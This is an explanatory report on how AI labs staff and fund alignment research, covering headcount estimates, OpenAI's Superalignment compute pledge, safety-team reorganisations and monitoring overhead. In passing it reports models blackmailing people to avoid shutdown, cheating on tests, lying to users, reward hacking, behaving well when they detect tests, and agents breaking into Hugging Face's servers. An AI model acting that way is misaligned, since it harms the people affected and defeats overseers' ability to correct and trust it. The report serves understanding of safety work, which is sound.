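# People or Computing Power: How AI Labs Staff Alignment Research, and Whether Human Review Can Keep Up

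## What are the two strategies, and what does alignment research need?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users want. It concerns the system's aims, so an aligned system can still fail for lack of skill. It can also do harm. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of a system that is aligned with a scammer because it runs a massive phishing campaign for them. Alignment research tries to find out whether a system has the aims its makers intended, and to change its training if it does not. Most current work deals with large language models, the systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

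A company that wants more alignment research can hire more researchers. It can also buy computing power and have AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, do part of the researchers' work. At the beginning of 2025, the second strategy was still mostly a plan. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all research code there, whereas people had written most of it by hand a year earlier. How far either strategy can go depends on the resources that alignment research requires.

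### One project, from question to result

Leike's essay outlines one. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 were trained heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Most of them would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Researchers call this kind of harmful behaviour agentic misalignment when the model is acting as an agent.

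Someone first has to choose which problem to study. Besides blackmail, the same generation of models cheated on coding tests and lied to users, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. Choosing among such problems takes thought but almost no computing power. It is also quick, since Leike says decisions that depend on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's working time.

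The researchers then design a test that would reveal the behaviour if it were there. Anthropic's main tool is automated auditing. The team sets up a scenario, for instance a shopping assistant on the dark web, or an imminent shutdown that the model can avert only by harming people. One model, the auditor, tries to get the model under study to misbehave, and a separate judge model grades the transcript. People still have to decide which situations to cover and what counts as misbehaviour. The next step is to write the code that launches the scenarios, collects the transcripts and adds up the grades.

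After that, the machines run. To fix agentic misalignment, the Anthropic team made example data for the model to imitate, extra prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model, which scores answers during training. Agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onward. Leike credits one colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work.

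A model that scores near zero may have stopped blackmailing people, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Leike's team estimated the size of this effect by examining models' internal activity as well as their answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, they traced much of the awareness to one training dataset and removed that dataset, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Their best guess is that awareness explains a fairly minor part of the improvement, though Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

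In the last step, reviewers reread the code, sample the transcripts, and check whether the judge model graded sensibly and whether the result would hold outside the scenarios tested. Leike describes auditing as very imperfect but the best measure his team has.

The checked result is then added to a larger body of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an "overall safety assessment", a judgement based on all the evidence of how likely a model is to be dangerously misaligned. The paper formally defines this as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. No experiment measures this directly, because a developer cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what happens.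 Researchers instead use proxies (audits, readings of a model's internals, trials on weaker models), and someone has to judge how much these reveal about whether the model is dangerously misaligned.

### Four inputs and two strategies

The blackmail project used four resources. The first was researcher time, the hours of the people who choose, design and interpret experiments. The second was experiment compute, the computing power used to train, test or examine the models under study. The third was inference compute, the computing power used to run AI agents that do research ("inference" means running a model that has already been trained). The fourth was review capacity, the amount of research or code that qualified reviewers can check properly in a given time. The two kinds of compute may use the same chips, but they differ in what they are used for. In an audit, running the model under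 study uses experiment compute, while running the auditor, which does the probing a person would otherwise do, uses inference compute.

A staff-heavy strategy expands alignment research mainly by hiring and training human researchers. A compute-heavy strategy expands it mainly by buying computing power, above all to run agents. Working labs fall somewhere between the two, because researchers need computers to test models and agents need people to oversee them. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The poll gives a rough idea of how managers at one company valued these tools relative to staff at that time.

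The table sets out where the main costs of a project fall near either end.

| Step | Staff-heavy lab | Compute-heavy lab |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researcher time | Researcher time at first, later inference compute |
| Designing the experiment | Researcher time | Inference compute, some researcher time |
| Writing code | Researcher time | Inference compute |
| Training or testing models | Experiment compute | Experiment compute, growing with the number of experiments |
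| Interpreting results | Researcher time | Inference compute, some researcher time |
| Checking | Review capacity | Review capacity, growing with output |

People also use "compute-heavy" to describe a team that spends a lot on experiment compute, which is a different budget choice from spending on agents. If a team of ten starts training much larger models, its experiments get bigger, but ten people still choose the questions and read the results. Spending on agents adds labour, which produces more ideas, code and experiments, and more write-ups for someone to read. More experiment compute helps when researchers are waiting for results, while agents help when there are good experiments that nobody has time to run. Agents also need experiment compute for the experiments they launch, so a single figure for "safety compute" doesn't show which strategy a lab follows.

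### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether an agent can take over a step depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell if the step went well. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms they borrow from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria, success can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

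Writing the program that runs an audit and tallies its grades is a crisp task, because a second programmer can check whether the program runs the scenarios as specified.

Choosing which research proposal to fund is a fuzzy task, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experts agree on it. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6. For each motivating question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, where chance would give about 50%. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among preferences that the raters held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limiting how often any one proposal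 could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of those pairs. Some disagreements between researchers had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work at all. The higher agreement figures describe cases where experts could agree, so they overstate how much experts would agree on the choices a lab faces in practice.

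Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Other fuzzy tasks are easier. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but people recognise one reliably and can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has more fuzzy work than ordinary AI development, where a team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. They also find fuzzy decisions inside tasks that look crisp. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the result, and each decision affects how strong the experiment is as evidence.

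### Where the compute-heavy plan came from

Leike set out the plan on 29 March 2022, while at OpenAI, in a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called it "a minimal viable product for alignment", meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He wrote that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let organisations turn compute, and hence capital, into progress on alignment. The system could help without being smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel, and people could pick the best of a hundred ideas, or of a million. One drawback, he wrote, is that day-to-day alignment research resembles the rest of machine learning research, so a system that could do alignment research would probably be close to speeding up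 machine learning research more generally.

One alignment researcher, commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the Alignment Forum, liked the idea but rated getting good research out of early AI systems as about as important as doing alignment research by hand. The commenter wrote that delegation could fail in many ways, so work done in advance still mattered, and that doing a lot of alignment research might itself be a good way to learn how to automate it.

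OpenAI made the plan company policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale its work with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The announcement did not specify how much of this was for larger experiments and how much was for running automated researchers.

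Developers at the time aligned their models largely through human feedback, in which people rated answers and training pushed the model towards what they rated highly. This works while the raters understand what they are rating. OpenAI expected its methods to fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. An automated researcher of roughly human level is easier to align, because human researchers can still read and judge its work. If it proves trustworthy, its first job is to align a somewhat more capable successor, which then works on aligning the next one. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same chain as a series of agents, each of which helps produce the safety assessment for the next. The chain fails at the start if the first agent is already scheming.

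The other argument for automating alignment research was speed. The work may have to get done very fast, and people are "slow, and scarce", as Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, put it in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that adding automated researchers required only more GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while hiring people "doesn't scale that well". He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research.

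The last percent of the work matters so much when people's time is the limit. If agents take over a share *a* of the work, output per person can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is tenfold at 90%, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. The formula leaves out any new work that the agents create for people, such as checking. If checking a finished project takes 5% of the time a person once needed to do all of it, then at 99% automation people spend 6% of the old time on each project, and the hundredfold gain shrinks to about seventeenfold.

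### The first objection

All of this assumes that somebody can recognise good alignment research. Filan asked Leike where the training signal would come from, given that the field had little consensus on what good alignment research was. Leike agreed that it had little, and took this as a sign that the problem was hard and the field immature. But he argued that judging research is easier than producing it. A reader can see that a paper has a clever idea, sound experiments and good results even if they couldn't have written it themselves. AI systems could make judging easier still, for example by pointing out a bug in code that a person can then confirm.

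Filan still worried that an assistant trained on human approval might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right, and that people working with it would then become better at finding such criticism. Leike called the worry valid and proposed to measure the problem by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the checks caught it. He was sceptical of using alignment researchers' own judgments as the standard, because there are few such researchers, their time is expensive, and they disagree about a great deal.

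The *TASTE* figures support that last point. They are weaker evidence against his main claim, because a finished paper with results gives a judge more evidence than a proposal does. The claim seems most likely to hold for work that ends in a measurement and least likely to hold for choosing what to work on.

By January 2026 Leike had changed his position somewhat. In *Alignment is not solved* he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks and did not know why, although his team had worked for much of 2025 on how to supervise them. He no longer thought the plan had to wait for that progress, because several areas of alignment now had scores that an automated researcher could try to raise. Where judgement was still the bottleneck, he suggested letting models try many things, including those that better taste would have ruled out, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting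 ones many times. That would use more inference and experiment compute in order to rely less on taste, though a person or system would still have to do the filtering.

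## How many people do safety research at the labs, and what limits hiring?

The large AI companies do not publish how many of their employees work on safety. When a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked, they declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The resulting column, which Mint carried in March 2026, put the number of people working full time on safety at 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

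### What Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked for safety staff with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Because the definition was so broad, many of the 373 do something other than alignment research.

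The method also misses people whose safety work leaves no public trace, which may include engineers who joined last month or whose profiles give only a job title. The columnist concedes that the result is a rough approximation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and xAI did not reply.

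Anthropic's objection is plausible. An engineer on a training team who writes data to stop a model from blackmailing people might never describe the work as safety. But Anthropic keeps its own count private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the right figure is 150 or 500, and a company accused of neglecting safety has an interest in defining safety work broadly.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety staff must be a larger share of the technical workforce. Their share of all employees can also fall while their number rises, if the sales department grows faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

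A small team can produce a lot. According to the same column, a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of the Nobel-winning work on protein folding at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people.

### The wider field

Sources often put the whole field at about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, growing by 21% a year. Both figures come from a single dataset, which one person compiled for a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an unofficial wiki page, repeats the figures but cites that post as its source, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

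The dataset lists 67 active organisations, including university groups, nonprofits and start-ups as well as the labs. Together they have 604 full-time-equivalent researchers, with two half-time researchers counted as one. The largest entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a combined 85, or about 14% of the total. A further 500 or so people work in policy, governance and advocacy, according to the post.

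| | Glass.ai | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | 2025 |
| Organisations | Four labs | 67 labs, nonprofits, companies, university groups and public bodies |
| Work included | Alignment, security, protection of users | Technical safety research, including interpretability |
| Method | Automated crawl of public sources | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then a personal estimate |
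| Total | 373 | 604 |
| Anthropic | 119 | 40 |

Anthropic's two figures differ by a factor of three mainly because the counts include different people. The dataset counts teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It excludes security engineers, people who protect users, and researchers who work on safety only part of the time. The figure for each organisation is what the post's comments call "an intuitive guess", based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications.

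Readers of the post thought several of the guesses were low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more. Another pointed out that the new version had also raised the estimates for past years, which suggested that earlier counts had missed people, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low. That would put the field at 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author replied that the new version covered more organisations and used a different model of their growth. Some entries on the non-technical list look too high. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the dataset lists as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of advanced AI.

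The growth rate is less reliable than the headcount. The model gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. This leaves out hiring within each lab, and the curve mostly records the founding of new organisations. The early totals are also too high. The model puts about 50 people in the field in 2015, but one reader who knew the field then remembered at most 30, and the author accepted that 50 was too many. Going from 50 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes average growth of 28% a year, and going from 30 takes 35%. The 21% growth rate comes from a curve fitted to all the years since 2010 and is a poor guide to how fast any particular lab can add researchers.

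### One safety team or many

Estimates of the number of safety researchers differ partly because of how labs organise the work. A lab can put these researchers in a dedicated team with its own head or spread them through the product and training teams.

The best argument for spreading safety researchers across teams is that many faults arise in training, and the people who built the training know how to repair it. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, faster than it could vet them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system and the review process, while the engineers who owned the environments tested and fixed their own. The company flagged more than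 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking (raising the score by a shortcut that defeats its purpose) to tasks that did not work. A separate safety team would have struggled to repair all of that alone. Anthropic also expects many of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, to need large efforts across departments.

A dedicated team has other advantages. Newcomers learn faster among specialists, and overall safety is easier to assess when one group sees all the evidence. Suppose one specialist finds that a model can break into servers, and another finds that it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Each finding is more worrying in light of the other, but specialists in separate departments may never discuss them. A researcher inside a product team also reports to a manager whose job is to ship the product,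 which makes it harder to argue for a delay.

OpenAI has repeatedly moved towards the spread-out arrangement. Its Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was concerned with OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The reorganisation was the second in under two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research lead.

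The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web, a technology news site, that it had not. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological risk and cyber risk, an arrangement Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Constantin argues that no single team has an overview of all the risks any longer. OpenAI responds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and staff Jain has to combine their findings. Apparently nobody lost a job, so the change would not show up in a headcount.

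Anthropic's month-long freeze suggests that a lab needs both central teams and researchers spread across other teams. The central teams could set the standard and stop environments that failed it, and the environments' owners could fix them. Spreading researchers out becomes risky when nobody on a central team has both the time to look across all the work and the authority to stop a launch.

### What limits hiring

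Safety teams recruit from the same pool as the teams that make models more capable. In a LessWrong hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company asked for people with a strong machine learning background and added, "No specific safety experience needed." People with that background can also get jobs training new models, often at the same company. One commenter on the field dataset estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year.

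Training programmes bring in people who would not otherwise enter the field. The available figures are weak because they come from the EA Crux Project wiki, not the programmes themselves. According to the wiki, MATS, which places aspiring safety researchers with established mentors, takes more than 100 people a year. SPAR takes more than 50, from undergraduates to working professionals, and the ERA Fellowship takes more than 30, mostly early in their careers. The wiki estimates that 200–300 people a year enter safety research through structured programmes. The growth rates in the 2025 dataset imply that the field grows by about 280 people a year, technical and non-technical together, so the programmes could supply nearly all of the growth if everyone who finished took a job in the field. Many surely do not, and the labs also hire people who never took part in a programme.

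Large labs can easily afford stipends for trainees. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports people moving into safety research, pays $2,100 a week, according to the wiki. At that rate, stipends for a hundred fellows would cost about $11 million a year, not counting compute or the staff who supervise them.

Supervision is harder to buy. A newcomer with a machine learning background can write code and run experiments quite soon, but needs longer to learn which questions are worth testing and when a good-looking result is wrong. These skills are hard to define, and people mostly learn them by having an experienced researcher read their proposals and challenge their results. This takes time from the experienced researcher's own research.

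Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers, ten of whom are experienced enough to supervise, and each supervisor can train two newcomers at a time. If a newcomer needs two years to become independent, the lab can train ten people a year and grow by 25%, however much money it has. If three supervisors leave, the lab can train only seven people a year until it replaces them, so it loses three potential new researchers each year on top of the three who left.

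Nobody has measured how many experienced supervisors the labs have. The wiki puts the median experience in the field at two to five years but rates its data on this as very poor. A better clue comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Robinson wrote that three and a half years at OpenAI had made him one of its longest-serving employees. That fits the wiki's figures for the company's growth, from 300 people in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025.

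Robinson also thought OpenAI was overlooking experienced people in other fields. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and, as far as he knew, had never met a colleague with a background in keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people would help most with containment, incident reviews and layers of backup, but they would not settle how to align a model. Robinson calls alignment a scientific problem and says the obstacle is not knowing how to do it, rather than a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, a lab could fill its operational safety posts fairly quickly by hiring from aviation or nuclear power, but researchers who can do the science would stay scarce.

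AI agents may make the shortage of supervisors worse, because they change whom a lab hires. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents expanded. According to figures from the study reported by The Geek, a Russian technology site, in *ИИ меняет рынок труда* ("AI is changing the labour market"), juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff over a year. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation.

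This makes sense for any single lab, since agents already write most of the code that a junior researcher would once have written. But people usually acquire judgement in junior jobs. If every lab hires only people who already have judgement, the supply of such people depends on universities, nonprofits and programmes such as MATS. The study covers the whole of Anthropic, so alignment teams may have kept a different balance.

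### Moving people instead of hiring them

A lab that needs safety staff in a hurry can transfer them from other work. Anthropic did so twice in 2026.

The first transfer began in April, but Anthropic did not disclose it until 31 August. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers to safeguards and security from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

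That was more people than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company a few weeks earlier. So a lab can more than double the number of people working on safety, in the broad sense, almost at once if its leaders are willing to delay products. But very little of this work was alignment research. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters and retired old infrastructure, which is similar to work product engineers already know how to do.

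The second transfer went further towards alignment. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

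People who have trained large models bring skills that alignment work needs, and labs don't have to run a recruitment campaign to get them. The senior ones can also manage others from the first day. Existing alignment researchers will still have to teach them what counts as good evidence that a model is aligned. Anthropic has not published how many of the 100 are going to alignment. Even so, the two transfers weaken the claim that labs have few safety staff because talent is scarce. Labs employ many people who could do parts of this work, but assign most of them to something else.

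### Departures

Labs have also lost safety staff in 2026, some of them senior. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February. In his farewell note he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Heidecke left OpenAI in July.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). CBS News also reported the company's statement and the researchers' public letter.

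OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

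In its full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had done, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

Robinson resigned the same month. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he accused OpenAI of rushing from launch to launch without the care its technology required. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

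OpenAI dismissed only four of its thousands of employees, but those four did specialised work. Korbak dealt with the outside investigators, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for classifying dangerous capabilities. The 2025 dataset lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. Even if the true figure is several times that, few colleagues could have taken over these jobs without preparation. The dismissals may also affect recruitment. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, and researchers choosing between employers will probably consider that warning whether or not it is true.

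On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. They will get access to source code, training data and unreleased models as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months, but objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In the 2025 dataset, Apollo had 19 technical staff and the four organisations together had 94, and those assigned to OpenAI are unavailable to other labs while they are there.

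## How much computing power do labs give to safety research?

Labs publish even less about the computing power they give to safety research than about its staffing. The most complete record is for OpenAI's Superalignment team, because people who worked with it later told reporters how much of the promised computing power the team received.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" limited the pledge to what the company had secured by July 2023. Many people understood it as a share of all OpenAI's computing power. A South China Morning Post headline described it as a fifth of the company's computing power, and a year later Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described it as 20% of the company's computing resources.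 Leike wrote in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The phrase "over the next four years" is less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source close to the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year for four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

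These readings differ a great deal in total. If *C* is the July 2023 stock, using 20% of it for four years comes to 0.2*C* × 4 = 0.8*C*, measured in years of use. Using 5% a year comes to 0.2*C*, a quarter as much. Saving most of the promised computing power for the end also comes to 0.2*C*, but OpenAI could then give the team almost none until July 2026 and still technically keep its word.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

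Even on the most generous reading of the pledge, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of total compute as the total grows. If total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, that share falls to 20%/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

| Growth in total compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Triples each year | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 0.25% |
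| Quadruples each year | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% |

OpenAI's growth has been close to that in the bottom row. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and puts OpenAI at 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure, about 20,600, would have been 5% of the company's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

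The calculation is rough because it starts in December 2023 instead of July, and because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which puts the share between 0.9% and 1.6%. If OpenAI had promised a rolling 20%, the commitment would have grown to about 350,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than three times all the computing power it had two years earlier.

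### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave the team an allocation in its regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

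The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, the public pledge did little to protect the team in an internal budget dispute.

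Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded their team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson's inside account, describes how the company split the team up and merged it into others. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A team member told TechCrunch much the same, according to the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

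A more exact figure came out in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, and Tech Brew's summary of the article gives the same range. One researcher said most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

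Four people is a sizable share of such a small team, but some of them may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. The range also comes from people involved, not from a published budget.

The reported share can still be compared with the different readings of the pledge. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily through 2024, it had about 170,000 H100-equivalents when the team closed. A fifth of the December 2023 stock would have been about 12% of that total, and 5% of the December stock, the even-spread reading, about 3%. Using the smaller July 2023 stock, the even-spread figure could fall to around 2%. The reported share is therefore far below the most generous reading, somewhat below the even spread, and compatible with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. But according to the New Yorker, when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because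 the commitment had never been realistic. This is some evidence against a plan to deliver later, since she could have mentioned it.

### OpenAI's later account

On 22 July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was giving instead. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was still upholding the commitment, which he described as giving at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

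The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence, but it described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer. The subheading also introduced the 20% together with the new team, as resources for "this effort". Counting all safety work towards the pledge makes it much easier to meet, since a company selling a chatbot has to do a lot of that work anyway. The four years end in July 2027, so by OpenAI's account it also still has time.

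### What labs disclose now

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the old one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Detectors that need little compute examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* ("What it means that AI companies are having alignment problems") notes that the figure is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and that the overhead varies with the workload.

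According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. This may take a lot of computing power. If the monitored work originally used half of a lab's compute and monitoring added a 20% overhead to that work, total compute would rise by a tenth, and monitoring would make up about 9% of the new total. The lab could then truthfully report that 9% of its compute goes to safety, even if its alignment researchers got no more than before.

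It is also hard to count how much compute a pause in training gives to safety research. While OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, so at least some compute went to safety work. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run for at least six weeks, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("The head of Anthropic proposes limits on model training") gives the purposes as better protection of the model's weights and better alignment. The delay frees many chips, but Anthropic could use them for serving customers or other research as easily as for alignment.

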